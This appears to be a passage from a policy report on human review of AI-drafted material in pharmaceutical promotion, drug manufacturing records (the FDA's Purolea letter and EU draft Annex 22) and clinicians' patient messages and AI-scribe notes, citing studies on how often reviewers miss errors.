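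Television and radio advertisements may currently state only the major risks if they tell people where to find the rest. The FDA plans to remove that option and expected to publish a proposed rule in December 2026, according to *A Big Change is Coming*, an article by the Independent Medical Alliance, an advocacy group. Experts quoted in RAPS's *Experts* think the cost of stating every risk could make the change a ban in practice. If the FDA adopts such a rule, companies will have to review their broadcast advertisements again or drop them.

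### What happens when drafting becomes five times faster

A hypothetical company has six medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) reviewers, two from each discipline, who each have 25 hours a week for reviewing. The company produces 40 promotional pieces a week. Each piece needs one reviewer from each discipline, and each reviewer spends an hour on it, including a second look after revision. The reviews take 120 of the team's 150 available hours a week.

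AI drafting then raises output to 200 pieces a week, which need 600 hours of review. The team can finish 50, so the queue grows by 150 a week. After a month, 600 pieces are waiting, or twelve weeks' work. To keep up, the company could hire 18 more reviewers, or keep the same six and let each review shrink from 60 minutes to 15. Reviewers tend to speed up when their queue grows, so reviews could shrink without a manager ordering it, and the audit trail would still show three approvals per piece.

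A much smaller rise would also exceed the team's capacity. Basu cites an industry benchmark in which US production of promotional material grew 29% in a year. The same growth would bring this team's workload to 155 hours, slightly more than it has. Cohen reports that MLR resources across the industry are flat or falling, though Veeva has a commercial interest in selling a solution.

The company could pre-screen material with AI, tier review by risk, or use content modules, which are blocks of text and images that reviewers approve once for repeated use. The table shows each option applied to the 200 pieces.

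| Arrangement | Assumed review | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Three reviewers, 60 minutes each | 600 |
| AI pre-screening | Three reviewers, 40 minutes each | 400 |
| Tiered review | 120 low-risk pieces: one reviewer, 10 minutes. 60 medium-risk: two reviewers, 30 minutes each. 20 high-risk: three reviewers, 60 minutes each | 140 |
| Approved modules | 20 new modules: three reviewers, 60 minutes each. 200 assembled pieces: one reviewer, 20 minutes | 127 |

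Pre-screening saves a third of the review time under these assumptions but still leaves the team 250 hours short. With tiers and modules, the work fits within 150 hours because most pieces no longer get three full readings.

### What reviewers no longer see

With AI pre-screening, reviewers still receive every piece, but they do not see the mistakes that the AI has already removed. Those mistakes can be useful as warnings. A reviewer who finds two wrong references on the first page will probably check the rest closely, whereas an otherwise clean draft with one serious error gives no such warning. Reviewers may also stop opening the references that the AI has marked as correct, and they may never learn that it tends to miss a certain kind of error.

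Companies could probably save time in reviewing promotional material. Veeva's *AI in MLR* (2026) surveyed 101 people at 10 drug companies. Of the 65 who answered the relevant question, 82% said they commonly spent time correcting unsupported claims or missing references, and 42% named spelling, grammar or punctuation. The respondents worked at companies whose leaders had joined a focus group on Veeva's AI product, so they may not be typical of the industry.

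A widely repeated forecast that AI will drive 38% of the MLR process by 2028 comes from the same survey. Only 52 people answered that question, and the 38% could be a share of tasks, hours or decisions. Sign-off would change most if it meant decisions.

Vendors' performance figures are also hard to interpret. Basu cites an unnamed platform vendor whose clients had "up to 50% fewer content reviews" and 86% fewer submission errors after they started managing claims as structured records. The 50% may apply only to the most successful client, and fewer reviews could mean either better drafts or less scrutiny. Neither figure measures how many misleading advertisements the process let through.

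Before a company shortens any reviews, it could run its own test of the AI on promotional pieces with known faults and compare the AI's findings with those of experienced reviewers. The FDA's letters would make good test cases, especially those about the overall impression a piece gives. But the letters are public, and a model may have seen them in training, so the company should change the drug names and details first.

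In tiered review, material the company has classed as low-risk gets little human review. In the example, one person spends ten minutes on each of 120 of the 200 pieces, and most of those may never reach a medical reviewer. If the company has put 5% of the 120 in the wrong tier, six pieces a week will miss the fuller review they need.

A company that judges risk by how much text has changed can easily put a piece in the wrong tier. A new photograph on an approved email looks like a small change, but the FDA's complaint about the leukaemia advertisement was partly about its images. The person or AI that assigns the tiers in effect decides which experts will see each piece, so the company needs to check those decisions. It could give a random sample of pieces rated low-risk a full review before release.

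Modules let the three reviewers examine each block carefully, but the reviewers do not see every combination of blocks. In the example, one reviewer spends 20 minutes on each assembled piece. The company could save another 67 hours a week by dropping that check, but then nobody would read the finished piece before it went out.

As with UK templates, modules that are fine alone can mislead when combined. The FDA alleged that two emails from QOL Medical misleadingly implied that its drug Sucraid, which treats a rare enzyme deficiency, could treat irritable bowel syndrome. The emails asked doctors about patients with unresolved symptoms like those of the syndrome, and also invited them to learn about the drug. Covington's summary does not suggest that QOL Medical used modules, but a company could easily store the question in a module about symptoms and the invitation in one about the product.

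Basu proposes storing each approved claim with its evidence, its permitted audiences and a list of forbidden variations. Fixed rules, which always give the same result for the same text, would then check new drafts. This should catch "prevented" where the approved claim has "reduced", if someone has put "prevented" on the list. The company could add rules about which claims may appear together, but someone would still need to read the assembled piece for bad pairings the company had not foreseen.

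The company could also make fewer pieces. According to the benchmarks Basu cites, sales and other field teams rarely or never use 77% of approved content. If that was true of the hypothetical company before it adopted AI, its reviewers were spending about 92 of their 120 hours a week on material that hardly anyone used. Managers can't always predict which pieces will go unused, but they could require a named user and a planned date for each one before it enters review. This rule would matter more once AI made an extra draft almost free, because the company would still pay as much for reviewers' time.

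## Manufacturing records: the Purolea warning letter and the EU's draft Annex 22

Under US law, a drug company can choose who approves its advertisements, but its quality unit must approve the instructions for making its drugs. In an April 2026 warning letter to a small manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan, the FDA applied this rule to documents written by AI.

In July 2025, European regulators proposed a different approach in a draft annex to the EU's GMP guide. The annex would bar generative AI, meaning models that produce new text or images, from critical manufacturing uses even if a person reviews the output.

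### What the FDA found at Purolea

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic products, including one labelled for shingles and another for genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected its plant from 28 to 30 October 2025. The owner told them she used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. According to the FDA's warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), she had used AI to create specifications, procedures, and master production or control records.

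A specification sets the limits that an ingredient or product must meet, such as the number of bacteria allowed per gram. A master production record is the recipe for a product, with its ingredients, quantities, steps and checks. Staff work from a copy each time they make a batch, so a mistake in the master record can affect every batch.

The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without first doing process validation, which means showing that a process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. For a skin cream, a company might make several full-size batches and test samples from the top, middle and bottom of the tank to confirm that the active ingredient has mixed evenly. When the investigators raised the missing validation, the owner said she had not known it was required because the AI agent never told her.

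Purolea's use of AI was a small part of what was wrong at the plant, and the company would very likely have received a warning letter without it. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes and did not adequately test its ingredients, including some at risk of a type of contamination that has caused fatal poisonings around the world. The quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

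The FDA did not identify a wrong instruction in any of the AI-written documents. Its one specific example of overreliance on AI was the missing validation. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well AI writes manufacturing records, but it shows how the FDA applies its existing rules to AI-written ones.

### What the quality unit must approve

The FDA cited two sections of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR). Section 211.22(c) makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The FDA told Purolea that if it used AI to help create such documents, it had to review them to make sure they were accurate and complied with GMP. Purolea's failure to do so violated section 211.22(c). The section doesn't mention who writes the first draft, so the FDA did not need a new rule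 for AI.

Section 211.100 requires written procedures for production and process control. The departments concerned must draft, review and approve these procedures, and then the quality unit must review and approve them. A company that has AI write a mixing procedure and sends it straight to the quality unit has skipped review and approval by the people who run the mixer.

Section 211.186, which the FDA did not cite, adds a further safeguard for master records. It requires one person to prepare, date and sign the record, and a second to independently check, date and sign it. If the first person pastes in an AI draft without reading it closely, the second person's check is the only real review.

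Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This condition is broader than 211.22(c) and, taken literally, covers an agent's answer about whether a test is necessary, as well as the documents the agent drafts. The letter is addressed only to Purolea, but the regulations behind it apply to all manufacturers of finished drugs for the US market, so others would be wise to follow the same condition.

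### Why a signature would not have caught the omission

Even if the owner had read and signed every page the AI produced, she would still have shipped drugs from an unvalidated process. The documents might have been clear and consistent, but the AI never mentioned the validation requirement, and she did not know that anything was missing.

Looking up the regulation might not have helped her either. Section 211.100, which the FDA cited for process validation, does not contain the word "validation". It requires procedures designed to assure the drug's quality, and the FDA explains in separate guidance that companies must validate their processes for this. A reviewer could compare an AI-written procedure that left out validation with the section line by line and find nothing wrong.

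The FDA's condition requires an authorised reviewer, but in a very small company the owner may be able to authorise herself. Another section, 211.25, requires staff to have the education, training and experience to do their jobs, which matters more here than authorisation. The FDA also advised Purolea to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation and help it meet GMP requirements. A consultant who knew the rules would have noticed the missing validation, whether or not AI was used.

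A company might, for example, ask a language model to write the procedure for mixing a medicated cream. Before opening the draft, the reviewer should list what the procedure and its supporting documents must cover, using the regulations, FDA guidance and the company's experience with similar products. Comparing the draft with this list is the best way to find omissions. The reviewer should not ask the same model to write the list, because it may leave out the same things.

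The reviewer then needs to trace each number to evidence. If the draft specifies mixing for 20 minutes at 60°C, someone should be able to show the experiments that support those figures. The model may have generated values that are typical for creams but would break down this cream's active ingredient. If there is no evidence, the company has to run the experiments before approving the procedure.

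Some faults are visible only in the plant. The draft might require a mixer that the company doesn't own, or a sample from a part of the tank that nobody can reach. The reviewer should watch an operator follow the procedure on a trial batch. The reviewer should also read the related documents together, since a model that wrote them in separate sessions may have used different bacterial limits in the specification and the master record.

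All this could easily take longer than writing the procedure did, because AI saves time on the wording but not on gathering and checking the evidence.

A company also needs to know whether its reviewers can find faults. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, suggests testing them on specific failures, such as a fabricated reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. He compares this with tests of sterile filling, in which operators fill containers with a nutrient broth instead of medicine. Any bacterial growth shows that the operators and the process together failed to keep the broth sterile. Drapeau would approve a reviewer for one task with one version of one AI system, and reassess the reviewer if any of these changed.

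Drapeau's examples are all faults in what the AI wrote, so after the Purolea letter a company should also test reviewers with documents that leave out a legal requirement. It would need many test documents, because a reviewer who finds all 20 planted faults could still, at 95% confidence, miss as many as one in seven such faults in general.

### Why an electronic signature belongs to one person

Most large manufacturers approve documents electronically under 21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's rules on electronic records and signatures. The company must verify a person's identity before issuing them an electronic signature. Each signature must be unique to one person, and the company may not reuse or reassign it. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship.

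The FDA has these rules because a click, unlike handwriting, gives no evidence of who signed. If four people share a login called "QA1", each can deny having approved a faulty procedure, and an inspector cannot tell whether the person who approved it had the right training. Part 11 therefore requires companies to have written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their electronic signatures. Signatures that don't use biometrics must also have at least two components, such as a user name and a password, and only their owners may use them.

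An AI agent cannot have its own signature under these rules because it is not an individual, and it may not use someone else's. If a quality manager gives an agent her password and it approves documents she has never seen, the records will falsely show that she approved them.

Part 11 does not ensure that the signer has read anything. After signing once with both signature components, a person can sign more records in the same session with just one of them, such as the password. A manager could approve fifty AI-written procedures in five minutes and comply with Part 11, but this would not fulfill the quality unit's duty to review them.

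### What the EU draft allows and excludes

The EU draft sorts AI by type of model before it deals with reviewers. The inspectors' working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator, wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates. The FDA and the MHRA were observers, according to Drapeau. PIC/S's *Annex 22* is six pages long and supplements Annex 11, the part of the GMP guide on computerised systems. Manufacturers outside the EU that export to it would also have to follow Annex 22.

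Draft Annex 22 applies to machine-learning models in critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models for these uses must be static, meaning they do not learn from new data during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications.

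A deterministic model can still be wrong. For example, it might miss a certain kind of crack in a vial every time. But testers can find and reproduce the fault, so their results are a better guide to how the model will perform in the factory.

This reasoning doesn't fully support excluding language models. A company can make a language model's output nearly repeatable by freezing the model and setting it to choose the most likely next word every time, but the draft would still exclude it because language models are excluded by name.

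Suppose a company wants a camera system to reject vials that contain glass particles. Under the draft, an expert in the process must first describe the images the model will receive, including rare cases such as air bubbles that look like glass. The company then sets its acceptance criteria before testing starts. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company needs to know how many particles its human inspectors miss. Drapeau thinks most organisations have never measured this kind of error rate.

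The test images must be new to the model, and staff who have had access to them should help train it only alongside a colleague who has not. During testing, the system should record what influenced each decision. A heat map might show, for example, that the model is reacting to reflections instead of glass. If the confidence score for a result is low, the company should consider having the model output "undecided". Once the system is in use, the company must monitor its performance in case something like a change in lighting affects it.

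The draft requires enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence" but doesn't give a number. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1% of contaminated vials, the company would need to test the model on about 300 of them, and the model would have to catch every one. The company might need another 300 vials for each other type of defect.

The draft lets companies use language models for non-critical purposes if suitably qualified and trained staff are responsible for ensuring that the output is fit for its purpose, an arrangement it calls human-in-the-loop. It uses the same term for critical models that advise a human operator and that the company has tested less thoroughly. For these models, the company must monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any manual process and keep records, and it may also need to have someone check every output.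 ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, a short guide from a GMP training organisation, presents these duties as part of the rule on language models. In the draft, they apply to the models it permits in critical uses, and a company using a language model need only consider them where applicable.

The boundary between critical and non-critical uses is unclear for documents. Training slides about the staff canteen are non-critical. A master production record affects the quality of every batch, so draft Annex 22 seems to rule out having a language model write one, as Purolea did. But a manufacturer could argue that a draft record has no direct impact until a person approves it. If regulators accepted this argument, companies could use language models for almost anything that a person signs afterwards, but if they rejected it, companies could not use them even for a first draft that an expert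 would rewrite.

Some companies already want to use language models close to this boundary. In the announcement for a talk on validating such models, Bechmann and Rohani describe assessing batch records and certificates of analysis as common applications. A certificate of analysis gives a supplier's test results for an ingredient. A language model might extract every figure from it correctly, but that would not show that the supplier's tests were reliable. Purolea relied on such certificates without checking the reliability of its suppliers' tests.

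### The Qualified Person's certificate

EU law also requires a named individual, the Qualified Person, to certify each batch of medicine before release, regardless of how the company made and tested it. The Qualified Person normally needs a degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a related subject and at least two years' practical experience. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, they must ensure that the company has made and checked the batch in line with the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation, and must record this in a register. Authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects these duties.

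In the US, a company largely decides who signs for its quality unit. EU law sets the Qualified Person's qualifications and makes that person answerable for each certificate. In the EU, Purolea would have needed a Qualified Person before it could release a batch, and that person ought to have known about process validation.

Annex 16 of the GMP guide allows the Qualified Person to rely on other people's work and on the company's quality system instead of personally repeating every check, provided they have ongoing assurance that this reliance is justified. For the vial camera, the Qualified Person would want to know that the company had tested the model, used the approved version and investigated any alarms.

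This reliance can let an AI error through even when a person makes a genuine decision. Suppose a language model summarizes a 400-page batch record and leaves out a nine-minute temperature alarm. The Qualified Person might read the summary carefully and certify the batch in good faith. Draft Annex 22 would probably exclude this use, because the omission bears directly on product quality. If the final version allows it, the Qualified Person will need evidence of how often the model leaves out important events, or will have to check the full record.

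The EU has just replaced the legislation behind this system. The new directive repeals Directive 2001/83/EC (Council of the EU, 2026). The new rules were due to enter into force on 23 December 2026 but will apply only from December 2028, according to the Greek news site HealthStat.gr's *Δημοσιεύτηκε η νέα φαρμακευτική νομοθεσία στην Ευρώπη* (2026).

### The objection to banning a technology

Companies and other interested parties had until 7 October 2025 to comment on the draft (ECA, *Drafts of EU GMP Guideline Annex 11, Annex 22 and Chapter 4*, 2025). The EMA received about 1,300 comments, according to its notes of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* encouraged organisations to submit their members' comments together, so the total does not show how many companies held each view.

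Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's inspectors' group, said in a conference talk that many commenters objected to a categorical ban on particular technologies (reported in Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*). They wanted the rules to depend on what a company uses the model for, how critical that use is and what controls are in place. At the February meeting, industry associations asked the EMA to consider allowing language models even in critical uses if companies had a robust framework for managing the risks. The regulators replied that they did not yet have a position.

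Drapeau argues more broadly against judging models by whether their output varies. People also give different answers on different days, and the industry manages this with procedures, training and named responsibility. But he also gives four reasons why the draft's tests would be hard to apply to a language model. A company usually cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot show that the test cases are new to the model. The model's explanation of an answer may not reflect how it produced the answer. Its confidence in a phrase does not measure whether the phrase is true, and the supplier may change the model without the company noticing.

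Two of these problems look solvable. The draft lets companies collect test data after training, so a company could test a fixed version of a language model on its own records created after that version was released. The company could also run the model on its own servers, where the supplier cannot change it. The problems with explanations and confidence are harder to solve, and they make more work for the reviewer, who may have no indication of which sentences to doubt.

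In an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, Cuddy said the drafting group would consider whether the draft could move from classifying models as deterministic or probabilistic to addressing their impact on quality and patient safety, and how companies could reduce the risks.

The EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was an open session for experts, and on the second the drafting group reviewed their contributions in private. *Good manufacturing practice*, the EMA's page on the event, lists the questions put to the experts. Several concern guardrails, which are controls that block or flag unsafe output. The EMA asked what human oversight companies would still need if they had guardrails, and whether some critical decisions were unsuitable for generative AI under any combination of guardrails and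 oversight. Industry associations nominated some of the experts. The EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns the session on how to permit adaptive and probabilistic models to a speaker from EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade body.

Drapeau reports that no final text had appeared by 11 August 2026, so the July 2025 draft was still the regulators' published position. According to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the group aimed to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026 and planned to meet on 25 and 26 November. The Commission would then have to publish it. Manufacturers should check EudraLex Volume 4, the Commission's collection of GMP guidance, for a final version before they rely on the draft.

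### Permission with review, or exclusion by type

The table applies the US rules and the EU draft to four uses of AI.

| Use | US rules | EU draft of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model drafts slides for a GMP training day | Allowed if staff review them | Allowed if qualified staff check them |
| A language model drafts a master production record | Allowed if the quality unit reviews and clears it | Probably excluded |
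| A static, deterministic camera model rejects vials | Allowed if the company validates the system | Allowed if it passes the required tests |
| A language model alone decides to release a batch | Not allowed, because the quality unit must decide | Not allowed, because the model is excluded and a Qualified Person must certify the batch |

The FDA's and EU's approaches differ most over the master production record. The FDA permits AI drafts subject to review, which assumes that a manufacturer has someone who knows the rules well enough to notice what is missing and has time to look. That assumption is reasonable for a large company with an experienced quality unit, but it was not true of Purolea. Companies without such expertise may be the most tempted to ask an AI what the law requires.

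The FDA's approach does offer flexibility. A company can adopt a better model without waiting for regulators to reclassify it, and the quality unit has the same duties whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), a law firm's webinar announcement, argues that existing GMP rules in the US and EU can accommodate AI.

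The EU draft depends less on reviewers in critical uses. Its premise is that a person cannot make up for a model whose behaviour the company cannot test properly. Studies of clinicians reviewing AI-drafted messages lend some support to this caution. But the draft still relies on reviewers of language models in non-critical uses, and it would require companies to monitor operators' performance only where operators work with lightly tested models in critical uses. It also relies on companies to classify their own uses correctly. A firm that did not know it had to validate its process might also fail to recognize that a master production record was critical.

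If the EU drops the exclusion, it will depend on reviewers much as the FDA does, though with a Qualified Person at the end of the process. Regulators could test whether that is safe by giving quality staff a mix of procedures written by people and by language models, with the same faults and omissions planted in both. If reviewers missed many more faults in the models' drafts, the EU would have a good reason to keep treating language models differently. If they missed about as many in each, the EU would need another reason for the exclusion, such as evidence that language models make more mistakes than people when drafting procedures.

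## Messages and notes drafted by AI and sent under a clinician's name

A family doctor may have a minute or two between appointments to check each AI-drafted reply to a patient, whereas a drug factory's quality unit may spend days on one mixing procedure. Patients send their messages through a portal, a secure website or app linked to their medical records. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 90% of US health systems have one. The number of messages rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high, and many clinicians answer them after working hours.

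Hospitals also use ambient scribes, AI software that listens to the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the visit note. The clinician's name goes on both the messages and the notes.

### A reply to a portal message

Suppose a woman with asthma writes to her doctor that her inhaler no longer helps much and that she wakes up coughing. She asks whether she can use it more often. The hospital's record system passes her message to a language model, along with details such as her last visit note and earlier messages. The model's draft appears below her message, and the doctor can edit it or write a reply from scratch.

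The doctor should first decide how urgent the patient's message is, because a well-written draft can distract from that question. For example, a draft reply to a question about an inhaler might explain the technique clearly but not ask whether the patient is short of breath now. The doctor also needs to check the patient's record to see which inhaler she means, since some are for daily use and others for sudden symptoms. The doctor should edit the wording only after these checks.

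The doctor approves the reply by sending it. There is usually no separate certificate like the one for UK advertisements, so sending the reply must also serve as the doctor's statement that they have read it and that it is their advice. The system can store the original draft with the final reply, which shows what the doctor changed but not how closely they read the draft.

Patients often cannot tell that AI was involved. In one study reviewed by Hu and colleagues, patient advisers could not distinguish AI from human authors for 76% of messages. In another, 1,455 people compared replies to invented messages and preferred the AI-drafted ones. Their satisfaction fell slightly when the researchers disclosed the AI's role, and they liked the shortest disclosure best. Hospitals therefore have a small incentive not to mention AI unless the law requires them to.

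### A visit note from an ambient scribe

When a patient comes to the clinic, the doctor can switch on an AI scribe. The software separates the speakers' voices and transcribes the conversation, and then a language model turns the transcript into a structured note, as *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* explains. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a Canadian comparison of six products, found that nearly all took about a minute to write up a 15-minute visit.

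*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how clinicians at Stanford use an AI scribe to draft notes. The clinician records the conversation on a phone, and within minutes the draft fills four sections of the note: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The clinician can combine these with text from other tools. Another section contains an attestation that the clinician notified the patient and reviewed the note.

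Each section of the note needs a different check. The doctor can compare the history with what the patient said, but has to add any findings not spoken aloud, such as a wheeze heard through a stethoscope. The plan needs the closest reading because other staff may act on it. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes two errors by an AI scribe at a Dutch-language cardiology clinic. The scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care, which any reader would notice. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their cancer treatment. The second error is more dangerous because it looks like something a doctor might write.

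The clinic holds the clinician "fully responsible for what is signed". A wrong reply reaches the patient at once, and she may write back to question it. An error in a note may go unnoticed until another doctor relies on it months later, when the doctor who signed it no longer remembers the visit.

### What California, Texas and Illinois require

California's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health to disclose that AI generated the message and explain how to contact a human. The disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout a chat, and play at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters are exempt.

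The law also exempts any message that a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed. The asthma patient's doctor could therefore send the AI's reply unchanged and without a disclaimer. The law doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require the doctor to record the review.

AB 3030 allows a clinic to send AI-generated clinical messages without human review or sign-off, as long as it labels them as AI-generated and tells patients how to reach a person. Messages that a person has reviewed are exempt from the labeling requirement. This exemption is reasonable if reviewers catch most errors, but if they don't, it removes the warning from messages that still need it. State licensing authorities enforce the law against facilities and clinics, and the medical boards enforce it against physicians.

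Texas's *S.B. No. 1188*, which took effect in September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if they stay within their licence and no other law forbids the use. They must review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI for these purposes, even if they review the output.

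The law ties these duties to diagnostic use, so it is unclear how far they apply to scribes. A scribe that only writes down what people said arguably has no diagnostic purpose, but one that drafts an assessment and plan comes much closer to having one. Reviewing and disclosing in both cases would be safer for doctors, especially as a second Texas law from the same session also requires disclosure, according to the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*. Civil penalties under SB 1188 reach $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one. After three violations, a regulator can suspend or revoke a licence.

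AI Law Wiki's *California AB 3030* lists the California law as in force. Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence in Electronic Health Record* has a 2026 copy of the Texas section that opens with the same words as the enacted text. Neither source is official, so clinics should check the state codes for amendments before relying on these provisions.

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, limits what therapists can do with AI even if they review its output. Licensed therapists may use it for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for what the act calls supplementary support, which includes preparing therapy notes. They remain fully responsible for the output. Before using AI for supplementary support on a recorded or transcribed session, the therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and why, and get written consent. Accepting general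 terms of use does not count as consent.

A therapist may not let AI:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication;
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The act's third prohibition, which covers therapeutic recommendations, is the only one with an exception for human approval. The act is less clear about messages that AI drafts and a therapist edits. If a client writes that she feels hopeless, AI may not answer her directly, but her therapist might want to edit and send a comforting reply that AI drafted. The act's definitions of permitted support exclude therapeutic communication, which suggests that AI may not write even the draft. A therapist could argue that a reviewed message should be acceptable because the third prohibition allows AI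 to draft therapeutic recommendations for approval. The stricter reading fits the definitions better and is also safer, since each violation can cost up to $10,000.

The act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so as worded it requires psychologists, but not psychiatrists, to get written consent to use a scribe in a recorded session.

### How often clinicians miss errors in drafted messages

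The first widely cited evidence came from a study of GPT-4, a model now several generations old. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists in Boston answered invented messages from cancer patients and then edited GPT-4's replies to the same messages. They judged that the unedited drafts posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged the urgency of the case or failed to convey it.

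These figures don't show the error rates of current models or how much harm the doctors' editing would have prevented. The way the doctors edited is more relevant today. Their own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited versions 160. The content of the edited replies was also much closer to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. The doctors may have been adopting the model's assessment of the patient instead of using the drafts to express their own.

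Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice errors by giving 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error, and only one doctor addressed all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

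This is strong evidence that sign-off can fail, but weaker evidence of how often it fails. Four faulty drafts are too few to represent the range of errors a model makes. Doctors might take more care with patients they know, or less at the end of a long day. The study also did not measure how many errors the same doctors would have made in replies they wrote themselves.

Clinicians also protect patients by ignoring poor drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians at Stanford used only 132 of 1,570 drafts. The researchers used another language model to look for errors, and it found 0.27 per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. Clinicians seemed good at rejecting drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name. But some subtler faults, such as failing to tell a patient to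 seek urgent care, were relatively more common in the drafts they used.

That last finding is tentative. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, and clinicians may have corrected some of them before sending. The checking model also matched a doctor's error labels exactly on only half of a sample of 100 messages. Still, it makes sense that omissions would go unnoticed, as the missing process validation did at Purolea.

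Editing rates are a poor measure of how carefully people review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system* covers a service whose staff sent 16,006 suggested messages unchanged and edited 815, leaving 95% of the messages they used as the AI wrote them. The staff may have stopped reading closely, or the messages may have been simple enough to need no changes. Someone would have to check the sent messages for errors to find out.

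### Errors in scribes' notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. In the summer of 2024, 31 doctors used it to draft 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them for errors. Of those 356 drafts, they found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and real but inaccurate or misattributed information in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they rated at least one error as a serious or imminent risk to the patient if uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

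The true rate of serious errors could be higher, because the doctors reported only errors they noticed. They usually assessed a draft within hours of the visit but did not compare it with a recording. They were also volunteers, who may have been keener on the technology than their colleagues.

Doctors left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. Of the drafts assessed, 68% raised no concerns, so leaving a note unchanged is not necessarily careless. The differences between doctors are harder to explain. On average, one doctor changed 1.9% of the AI's words and another changed 69.3%. Style or specialty may explain some of this, but a hospital could reasonably look more closely at notes from the doctors who change the least.

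*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne, has a better design for measuring missed errors because it collected the transcript, the AI's uncorrected note and the clinician's final note for each visit. Comparing the transcript with the uncorrected note reveals the AI's errors, and the final note shows which of them the clinician corrected. The transcript would still lack any physical examination findings that the clinician didn't say aloud.

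### Time saved and time spent checking

AI-drafted messages have saved less time than hospitals hoped. In one of the live studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians spent as much time reading and writing as before, although they reported less exhaustion. In another, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary-care conversations found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

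Better models may reduce the editing that drafts need. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing who or what had written the replies. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, drafts from Epic, the record system's supplier, scored 2.38. Drafts from the hospital's own set-ups of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models, scored 1.46 and 1.41. The researchers did not measure actual editing time or establish that the drafts were safe.

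Scribes look more promising. In the cardiology clinic's first evaluation, documentation time per outpatient visit was about 30% lower. But such figures can mislead if doctors choose when to use the scribe, as they did in the Stanford emergency department. They may tend to use it for straightforward visits, whose notes would have been quicker to write anyway.

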